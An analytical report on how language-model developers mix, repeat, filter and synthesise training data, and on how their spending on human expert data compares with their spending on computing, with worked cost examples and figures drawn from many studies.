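A developer might have 10 billion tokens of excellent legal writing and 190 billion tokens of mediocre legal web pages. It can train on the good text alone, repeating it when it runs out, or on everything. If it combines the two, it has to choose what share the good text gets and when in training to use it. These choices can change how much the model learns, even if the developer buys no more data.

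### How often to repeat good text

Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on each document only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested repetition in about 400 training runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results in a formula:

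D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have the same effect. The constant r sets how slowly repeats lose their value, and came out at about 15. At that value, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

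Repeated text was worth less in newer measurements. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens averaged only half the value of new ones after four or five passes. In runs of 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten passes.

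With a fixed collection of text, larger models also reached their lowest loss in fewer passes, about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and about 4 for one with 2 billion. More passes than that made the models worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. Repeating one part of the data several times in a row did more harm than spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

### How strictly to filter

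These limits explain why the best filter depends on how long the developer trains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this with models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that kept the best 10%. In a run of 128 million training examples, the filtered data gave an average score 7.5 points higher than the unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million examples, the unfiltered data gave the higher score. By then the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times, but on each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

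The legal collection can show the same reversal. Suppose a new token of mediocre text is worth 0.3 tokens of good text. Suppose also that r is 2.5, which makes repeats worth half as much as new text after five passes, roughly as Chai and Xiong measured. The table gives the value of each strategy in billions of new, good tokens:

| Length of run (billion tokens) | Good text only | Everything, unfiltered | Good text up to four times, then mediocre text |
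|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 27 |
| 100 | 34 | 34 | 45 |
| 200 | 35 | 67 | 75 |

The strict filter is three times as good as no filter in the shortest run and about half as good in the longest. Training on the good text four times and then adding mediocre text does at least as well as either at every length. Four passes are best here because a repeated token's value falls to e^(−3/2.5), or 0.3, by the end of the fourth, after which a new mediocre token is worth more. If repeats held their value better, with r at 15, the strict filter would stay ahead of the unfiltered data much longer, until about 470 billion tokens.

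In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Even web pages with their words in random order helped a large enough model, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

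Developers are still far from being able to train without filters. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens in one collection of Common Crawl text would beat using a standard filter only at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the computing in the largest known pre-training runs. That would cost about $1.4 trillion at the chip price and speed assumed earlier for web text. Their experiments also did not include post-training. Some text, such as pages that state falsehoods in the style of reliable ones, could do harm at any scale. But in four subjects they checked, pages that supported the right answer to a test question outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

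Developers filter their data and repeat the best of it. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Olmo's web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures to predict which proportions would work best. In one example of their method, they discard the worst 40% of a topic and use the best 5% seven times. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% worked better than using the best quarter once. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports a simpler approach for two models released that year. They were trained with four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, which their developers expected to work better than one pass through a larger and poorer collection.

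### Recipes for mid-training

Mid-training lets a developer give scarce data a large share of the mixture without needing enough of it to fill that share of trillions of tokens. Olmo's mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens was about 27% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions with responses, and 5% scientific PDFs. More than half of the mixture was synthetic.

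Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate data in short training runs before including it. They typically trained one model on five billion tokens of the candidate data mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model trained on ten billion tokens of web text. They then tested the most promising data together in full runs of 100 billion tokens. In one such comparison, including the worked reasoning and instructions while keeping the total number of tokens the same raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and improved results in every group of tests.

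Small details of format can undo such gains. When the developers left in the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model inserted them into its answers. The grading program could then no longer find the answers, and the model's score on school mathematics fell from 49 to 0. The developers replaced the markers with blank lines.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model unrelated to K2-Horizon, shows how the shares can change over a much longer run:

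| Stage | Tokens | Instruction data | Reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 trillion | 3.5% | Not listed separately |
| 2 | 1.4 trillion | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| 3A | 220 billion | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| 3B and 3C | 140 billion | 9.1% | 22.2% |

The listed reasoning data comes to about 132 billion tokens. That is only 1.6% of the whole run, but reasoning data makes up a quarter of the last 360 billion tokens.

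Mid-training data seems to work best when it falls between ordinary text and the data for the final task. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that code prepared small models well for later training on programming, while general instruction data made almost no difference. In the builder's case, court opinions and contracts would presumably be better preparation than mathematics, though the study did not test law.

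### Early or late

Mid-training is based on the idea that the best data helps most near the end of pre-training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning data should come much earlier. They pre-trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. One version had no dedicated reasoning data, while the others drew a fifth of their tokens from worked problems and similar material. After the same kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the version with the fullest set of reasoning data averaged 56.7 on eight tests, compared with 37.9 for the version without any.

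The researchers also gave the version without reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning to see whether it could catch up. It then scored 34.0 on a set of tests, while the other versions scored between 37.3 and 51.0 with the normal amount of fine-tuning.

This is good evidence for including reasoning data in pre-training, but it doesn't show that an example is worth more early than late, because the early group also had more reasoning data overall. The pre-training mixture contained 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of up to about 32,000 tokens each, so doubling the fine-tuning data added at most 160 billion tokens, and probably far fewer.

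Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, changed only the point at which reasoning data entered training, keeping it at 20% of the total tokens their 150-million-parameter model saw. The loss on solutions to school mathematics problems was 1.744 when they spread the reasoning data over the whole run, 1.771 when they started it 40% of the way through, and 2.411 when they put all of it in the last fifth.

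A moderate delay therefore did little damage. Adding the reasoning data only at the end may have done much worse because it crowded out other text, since the last fifth of that run contained only reasoning data. In a separate test of different proportions, the loss was lowest with 20% reasoning data. It rose sharply with 100%, because the model trained on the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. Huang and colleagues did not test whether adding reasoning data early still helps after post-training.

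Other experiments also favour an early start. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek and colleagues recommend mixing specialised data into pre-training as early as possible, and say that developers who only fine-tune need a larger model to match the result. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract sequences helped most before the model had seen ordinary language. It helped less midway through language training, and after language training it brought no average gain on question answering.

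*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) instead found that good data had the most effect when placed halfway through a test that continued the training of a model with 3.9 billion parameters. This is because of the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards zero at the end, so the last data barely changes the model. Meta tried finishing Llama 3 on mathematics problems, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase lasted only 40 million tokens, or two to three steps, with a learning rate close to zero.

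So the evidence is against saving good data for the very last steps, but how early to begin is still unclear. The answer may also depend on the kind of data. Akter and colleagues found that a large, varied set of reasoning data worked best in pre-training, raising the average score to 64.1, compared with 55.0 for a small set of carefully made solutions. In fine-tuning, the small set did better, with 45.0 against 31.5. Repetition may explain part of the difference in pre-training, because the small set had only 1.2 million examples to fill 200 billion tokens.

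Developers have less choice about when to use data that experts write by hand than these experiments suggest, because early placement is mainly an option for the large sets that models write. A set of 100,000 expert demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, used four times, would make up 0.003% of a 15-trillion-token run, compared with 0.4% of a mid-training stage the size of Olmo's. The demonstrations may also arrive months after pre-training has begun.

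### What narrow training damages

Training on a narrow set of data can make a model worse at everything else, because it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Olmo's developers measured something similar by training on deliberately lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens:

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple-choice questions outside science | Questions with written answers |
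|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Without question-and-answer or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Compared with the final mixture, concentrating on mathematics and code raised the score in each by about four points and lowered the score on questions by seven to eight. Putting all the weight on questions raised the question score by almost nothing and halved the mathematics score.

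Developers usually limit forgetting through replay, which means mixing some of the earlier text into the new data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that as little as 1% stopped a model from forgetting its pre-training text. Developers often use more in mid-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture with 10% replay, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes reducing the share from 13% to 9% over three stages.

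Replaying web text does not protect every skill. When Olmo's mixture left out question-and-answer data, the model got worse at answering questions even though the mixture still contained web text. The 1% figure refers to how well a model still predicts ordinary text, which is an easier standard to meet. A developer that trains heavily on contract memos should therefore test the other skills it cares about and replay examples of those skills as well as web pages.

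Replay can even improve the skill that the new data teaches. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target subject. Adding general text during fine-tuning helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data, and adding it in mid-training helped as much as having up to 2.06 times as much. With models of 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Nobody has shown that a gain near twofold holds for a large model and expert demonstrations, but if it did, a developer could buy about half as many demonstrations for the same result, and the general text would require only extra computing.

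### What leading developers might do differently

Open training recipes vary too much to establish a standard practice, so they are a weak guide to the undisclosed mixtures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a final phase of 6.58 trillion tokens, including 0.93 trillion tokens of demonstrations. That phase has about 66 times as many tokens as Olmo's mid-training.

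The experiments give some idea of how a richer developer's choices would differ. With more computing power, looser filters work better. Larger models can make fewer useful passes over a fixed collection, so the leading developers probably have more use for new text, whether licensed or generated. They also have expert data that the open projects mostly lack, and might give it a larger or smaller share of the training mix than any open recipe would lead one to expect. These are inferences from much smaller models, and a developer with a better filter or training method could reasonably choose otherwise.

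Outsiders can't work out how a model's training data was mixed from its test scores. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of a model that differ only in the last part of pre-training, when 7% of one version's data was instruction data. That version scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was enough to change the order of public rankings. Some of that gain may come from practice with the style of exam questions. Ettinger and colleagues found entire test sets inside popular instruction data, and removing them substantially lowered some scores, but not all. When developers don't disclose their training data, an outsider who sees one model beat another by 7 points can't tell whether its developer bought better data, used the same data later in training, or trained on text that resembled the test.

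## When machine-made data can replace the expert

Models generated more than half of Olmo's mid-training mixture and nearly half of K2-Horizon's main corpus. Models now rewrite web pages, write answers for other models to imitate, judge answers and create graded tasks. How much paid work this replaces depends largely on whether anyone can check the output without an expert.

### Rewriting web pages

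The cheapest method starts from existing text. For example, a model can turn the law firm's blog post into questions and answers, though the legal knowledge still comes from whoever wrote the post.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports some of the largest gains, though it comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so benefits from impressive results. The company's researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The model trained on their rewritten text averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained on ordinary web text. It matched the other model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, so it learned 7.7 times as fast. That figure overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers rewrote only pages that had passed a quality filter, while the ordinary text had gone through very little filtering. Compared with a model trained on NVIDIA's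 rewritten text, theirs learned 2.7 times as fast.

A smaller experiment separates rewriting from filtering. Models with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of web text plus another 10 billion that varied:

| Second 10 billion tokens | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5 |
| Poor web text | 45.6 |
| More original text | 46.2 |
| Poor web text, rewritten | 48.6 |
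| The same good text, rewritten | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4 |

So a developer with a limited supply of good text seems to do better by rewording it than by repeating it.

Rewriting has also become very cheap. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that pages rewritten by a model with 1 billion parameters were usually about as useful as those rewritten by one with 27 billion. They then used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $29,000, or 6 cents per million tokens. In 2024, Interconnects put the price with GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens.

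Rewritten text works best when mixed with ordinary text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text. This may be because they evaluated models with test questions, which resemble the rewritten formats, while Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary prose.

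Errors in the rewritten text matter surprisingly little. Only 68% of a sample of mathematics rewrites from Niklaus and colleagues' best generator contained a complete solution. Models still learned more from this generator than from one that always followed the format but produced much more uniform text. An answer key with that many gaps, however, would be useless. Rewriting can therefore replace much additional web text, but it can't replace the lawyer who writes the builder's folder, because web text doesn't contain the folder's emails.

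### Does training on model output ruin later models?

Shumailov and colleagues made this worry famous in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The output got worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

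In the main experiment, each generation's output replaced the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that keeping the original text and adding the new output to it changes the result. In a simple statistical model, where e is the error of the first generation, the error after n generations is

n × e if new output replaces the old data

at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e if it joins the old data

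After ten generations, the error is 10e in the first case and at most 1.55e in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65e. Real developers keep their human text, so they are closer to the second case.

Researchers have recently shifted from asking whether collapse happens to asking which kinds of synthetic text cause it. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation of training on synthetic text. They found no degradation from rewritten pages, but textbooks that a model wrote from little more than a topic produced the pattern that collapse theory predicts. Nobody has published a test of many generations at the scale of a leading model.

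*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, with SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It contains no ordinary web text. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even though the other two had extra training in the multiple-choice format. One of them had gone through English Wikipedia 17 times and the other had trained on educational PDFs, so neither used the best web text available. In a separate comparison of corpora by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, a good selection of web pages 11.8 and the best web corpus 13.8. SYNTH's developers also found that their models lagged on tests of broad web knowledge. The evidence suggests that machine-made data narrows what a model knows more than it causes sudden collapse.

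### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sets tasks for a stronger model, records its answers or actions, and uses them as demonstrations. The s1 project did this with mathematics. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) did it with software repair, fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in synthetic environments. The model then solved 48.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, about as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved eleven months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself scored about 62% in Anthropic's tests. The result wasn't due to the records alone, because another model trained on the same set did worse.

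If each record cost $2 to generate, the set cost about $10,000. Programmers who spent two hours on each at $100 an hour would have cost $1 million. (Both inputs are assumptions.)

The savings depend on having a teacher model that can already do the work. A developer that trails the leaders can train on their models' output, but the leading developer has no stronger model to copy where its own fails. Distillation also passes on the teacher model's mistakes unless they are filtered out. Tests can catch mistakes in code, but there is no equivalent test for a legal memo, so a confidently stated error would enter the training data.

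#### What copying does to the value of original data

Distillation by rivals shortens the time in which a developer can profit from the expert data it buys. Suppose 10,000 graded tasks cost $10.5 million and the resulting model brings in $2 million a month in extra profit until competitors catch up. With a lead of 12 months, the developer earns $24 million. If rivals distil the model and catch up after four months, it earns $8 million and loses money on the purchase. (These profits are invented.)

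The rivals copy the behaviour that the tasks produced without seeing the tasks or rubrics, and this makes exclusive rights to the tasks less valuable. A developer can still use the tasks privately to test its next model, and a rival that only imitates will usually stay somewhat behind.

Developers often forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. Willison (2026) describes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson for a US law that would make collecting training data fair use and bar such terms of service. Willison considers it hypocritical for developers to train on unlicensed text and then forbid distillation of their own models. The law would make open models more competitive, but it would also give developers less reason to pay for original expert data. They might then rely more on secrecy, for instance by hiding a model's reasoning from customers.

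### Models as judges

Developers have used models instead of people to compare answers for training since at least 2022. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published that year, a model judged which of two answers was less harmful according to written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI comparisons about as much as those from a model trained on human comparisons.

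A model's judgment costs far less than a lawyer's. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's judgment cost about $16. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, having a model read two 5,000-token memos costs 5 cents.

For GDPval (2025), OpenAI built an automatic grader to choose between pieces of professional work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Several experts together are more reliable than one because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five lawyers judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Asking one model five times helps much less if it always prefers the longer memo. A model trained on those judgments would then learn to write longer memos. GPT-4o showed a similar bias towards style when it preferred the LIMA copy to a far more accurate model.

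A model judge is therefore safest to use when it checks for something definite, such as whether a memo cites the email sent before the signing. It is a poor replacement for an expert when the developer wants to know which of two novel legal arguments would persuade a court.

### Generating tasks automatically

To generate a graded task, one model writes a problem and a way to score it, usually starting from a document or an earlier task. A second model attempts the task several times, and software discards any task which that model always passes or always fails. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and two other models show that synthetic data is the core of reinforcement learning for agents, but none of the developers has released that data.

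*RODS* (2026) describes a system that creates tasks during training. Whenever a 4-billion-parameter model had mixed success with a software-tool task, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote variants of it. An active pool of about 800 tasks worked as well as 17,000 prepared in advance. Writing the variants took eight chips 56 hours, as much computing as the training itself. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $900, or just over $1 for each task in the pool. Expert-made tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000, though they are usually longer and harder.

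Models can write the rubrics too. In *Autodata* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 examples from either a simple generator or an AI agent that acts as a data scientist. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answers against generated rubrics during training. The averages over three attempts were:

| Training data | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Simple generator | 0.727 | 0.500 |
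| AI agent | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The tests came from the same two generators, so they would miss any blind spot the models share. If a model generates the builder's folder and overlooks what the decisive email implies, a similar model will probably make the same mistake, and the judge will give it full marks even though it got the law wrong.

### Will paid experts become unnecessary?

The argument that machine-made data will replace experts starts from the fact that models already match experts at much professional work, so they can write the demonstrations. Where a model succeeds only occasionally, a developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones, because checking work is easier than doing it. Models can also invent an endless variety of tasks. If all this holds, developers will eventually have no need to buy training data from experts such as lawyers.

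There is strong evidence that models match experts on many tasks, including most of those in GDPval. But experts had to judge the work to establish that, and developers buy data mainly for tasks where their models still fail. Interconnects predicted in 2024 that developers would keep asking people for data wherever models "fail wildly". Those areas have since shrunk a great deal, which reduces demand for routine demonstrations more than for difficult tasks.

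The claim about checking needs some arithmetic. If a model produces a correct answer with probability p, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 5% and a = 90%, the result depends almost entirely on b:

| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
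|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 30% | 14% |

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an essay by the researcher Maximilian Idahl, uses the same 5% to argue that synthetic data can be better than its source, because a checker can pick out the rare correct solutions. This works for formal proofs, where a program verifies every step, and often for code with good tests. But if only 5% of legal memos were correct and a judge accepted one in ten of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the selected memos would be wrong. Checking a memo properly can also take almost as long as writing it, since the reviewer has to read the same emails.

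Automation can get around this by choosing the answer to a case first and then generating documents to fit it. For example, if a model writes the decisive email into a legal case file, the email's location can be recorded, which makes it easy to check whether another model found it. An expert still has to confirm that the email has the legal effect the answer depends on, but one confirmation may cover hundreds of cases built the same way.

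Variety is harder to guarantee. When Niklaus and colleagues had a Qwen model write 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 began with the same word and punctuation. SYNTH's developers found that rotating the instructions to one large model still produced a narrow range of questions. They trained a separate model to write questions and varied six features at random, including the question's difficulty and the kind of person asking. Software can count repeated openings and measure how similar two tasks are, but it can't detect, for example, that the tasks leave out something real construction disputes often depend on, because it has no record of those disputes.

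Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, makes a related claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that models don't know how professionals do a task or how a particular company wants it done. Foody sells access to people with that knowledge, and models may well learn much of the general professional knowledge from existing text. The claim about company-specific knowledge is more convincing, because a model has no basis for generating data about a private policy that appears in no training data.

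The argument is therefore nearly right for mathematics and much of programming, where cheap checks are reliable. In law, medicine and consulting, the expert's job shifts from writing answers to making sure the checks are reliable.

### Experts for the seeds, models for the volume

Many developers already have people supply a starting document and criteria and inspect the results, while models produce most of the text. The starting document needn't come from a paid expert. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using web pages, from which a larger model wrote increasingly difficult questions with answers. The model could decline if a page was too poor, which reduced the risk of invented facts.

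For the builder's case, a lawyer might spend seven hours on the original folder, at a price to the developer of $150 an hour, or $1,050. A model then writes 20 variants with different contracts, losses and hidden facts. The lawyer checks each for 15 minutes and rejects half. Ignoring the small computing cost, the ten accepted variants cost $75 each. They are a better purchase than a second original if each is worth at least 7% as much to the model. Variants that change only the dates might not be. (The hours and rejection rate are invented.)

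With thousands of variants, the lawyer can check only a sample. A sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including a faulty task if 5% of the tasks are faulty, but only a 39% chance if 1% are. Checking a small sample can show that a generator regularly gets the law wrong, but it will often miss a rare loophole that the model later learns to exploit.

Vendors that sell human expertise also use models heavily. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries, which don't include pay for the contractors who make the data. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. If contractors still get two thirds, they receive about $1.3 billion a year, which leaves $670 million for everything else. Given the three-to-one ratio, Mercor can spend at most about $500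 million of that on models without running at a loss, which is far less than it pays the experts. Foody says the models make staff better at their jobs, but that isn't evidence that they have replaced the contractors.

A buyer that orders "human data" may therefore get text written by a model, while the human contribution is the decision to include a certain email, the rule that a memo must cite it, or the rejection of a bad variant. The number of items or tokens is then a poor measure of how much expertise the buyer has paid for. The buyer would learn much more from a contract that specifies who chose the cases, who wrote the criteria and how many results an expert inspected. Such a contract would also distinguish planned use of models from a hurried contractor's secret use of a chatbot.

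### Should data get 80% of the computing?

If machines can improve data so cheaply, a developer might move much of its computing from training to data work. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* proposes that open projects use at least 80% of their development computing to filter, rewrite and generate text.

The calculation is simple. Suppose training on ordinary data takes computing C, and better data lets a model reach the same performance m times as fast. Training then takes C/m, so the developer can spend the rest on data without exceeding the original total. The largest share it can spend is

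1 − 1/m

For m = 6, that is 83%. Idahl derives values of m between 6 and 9 from several projects. Training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu's filtered pages matched the baseline's results with 300 billion, a factor of 7.9. The 7.7 comes from BeyondWeb. Olmo 3 gives a factor of about 6, because it matched a Qwen model trained on roughly that many times more tokens. Idahl adds that good data outlasts the model, so a data set used for three generations of models costs each of them a third as much.

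The formula gives the break-even amount to spend on data, not the best amount. If a share s of the budget goes to data, the rest does as much as m × (1 − s) times the original computing. Idahl puts the computing for the whole FineWeb project at 1.6% of a large training run. With m = 7.9, spending that share on data makes the budget as effective as 7.8 ordinary ones, while spending 80% makes it as effective as only 1.6. To match the result at 1.6%, the extra data work would have to raise m to about 39. Idahl's own example is better evidence that the first improvements are cheap than that data should take most of the budget.

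The multipliers are also hard to compare, as Idahl acknowledges. BeyondWeb's 7.7 is relative to a weak baseline, and Olmo and Qwen differ in much more than their data. A developer that already filters its text well can't expect another sixfold gain.

Spending 80% of a budget on data looks even stranger when rewriting is so cheap. Of a $12.5 million budget, $10 million would buy about 165 trillion rewritten tokens at 6 cents per million. The remaining $2.5 million would cover training a model with 100 billion active parameters on only 3 trillion of those tokens. The proposal is more plausible for expensive kinds of data work, such as having large models reason at length and then strictly checking the results. Like Patel, Idahl regards attempts in reinforcement learning as a form of data generation. Counting them that way could bring a developer much closer to 80% without changing what it does.

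The proposal covers only computing, so the 80% doesn't include experts' pay. A developer could follow it without hiring any lawyers, or it could spend millions on lawyers to write the criteria for choosing which generated memos to keep.

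## What developers spend on human data and how they buy it

Zhu and Kang argued in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025) that developers already spent more on human data than on computing. They estimated that data vendors' 2024 revenue was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models, and warned that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

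### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang added up revenue estimates for large vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. To estimate spending on computing, they added up public figures for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Those figures cover only each model's final training run, which produces the version customers use, and exclude data centres and all earlier research.

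A vendor's revenue, by contrast, includes sales to every customer, including data that developers used for tests, for failed experiments and for models they never released. None of the models that Zhu and Kang name comes from Google, although Google was Scale AI's largest customer, according to a Reuters report cited in Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The revenue total may therefore include Google's payments for data while the computing total leaves out its computing. Vendors' revenue also leaves out any data that developers make themselves, which is an error in the opposite direction.

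Of the costs missing from Zhu and Kang's comparison, experiments matter most. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final runs. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. If one of these shares held for all the developers in the comparison, data would have cost between 0.3 and 0.7 times as much as research computing, instead of 3.1 times.

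Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes interview cited by 硅星人Pro, and Scale AI had about $870 million. OpenAI alone spent more than twice their combined revenue on research computing that year.

Zhu and Kang also report that spending on data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while spending on computing grew 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that the 88-fold figure comes largely from Mercor, which was founded in 2023, and they don't expect such growth to last. The industry's total spending can't have grown that much. If Scale's and Surge's combined revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have been $24 million in 2023, far less than Scale alone earned that year. The figure could be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If three vendors doubled their revenue and a fourth grew 346-fold from almost nothing, the average would be 88.

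#### Two small training runs

The essay's two case studies give a cleaner comparison because each covers a single project. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing for the reinforcement learning of its model M1, which used about 140,000 items. At an assumed $100 an item, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which trained a model to turn questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 items, which would cost $60,000 at the same price, or 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing if the real price were only $10 an item.

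That is true if people made the items. Computing cost $3.57 per item for M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, and hardly any expert would make an item for so little. But the machine-made tasks in *RODS* cost just over $1 each, so 140,000 of them would cost less than a third of what M1's computing did. MiniMax has not published what it paid for its data.

Both sums also leave out the cost of the models the projects started from. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending on research computing at $141 million for the year to September 2025, ten times the assumed cost of M1's data.

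Zhu and Kang are probably right about a narrower case than their title suggests. A developer that already has a pre-trained model and wants it to write better contract memos may well pay lawyers more than it pays for chips. The buyer in Foody's example would have done so at $2,000 a task.

#### The figures for 2026

Vendors have grown quickly since then. 茄子, citing a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. Developers of general-purpose models accounted for $559 million of that, or about 91%. Mercor expected its annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of December.

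Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has also grown, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The quarterly figure is about 18 times what Mercor earned from all model developers in six months. Some of Anthropic's spending went to running Claude for customers rather than training. Assuming only a third went to training and research, that third would still be about six times what Mercor earned.

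Anthropic can also buy data from other vendors, so its total costs are a better guide to the most it could have spent on data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. Computing and infrastructure account for nearly $10 billion of this, if all of that spending counts as an operating expense. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching donations. That leaves about $5.5 billion for salaries, share awards, marketing, offices and data together. Anthropic therefore spent much less on data than on computing, but its data spending for the quarter could have been $200 million or $2 billion.

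The figures for 2025 also don't show spending on data separately. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on computing, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI divides companies' spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it can't separate staff from everything else.

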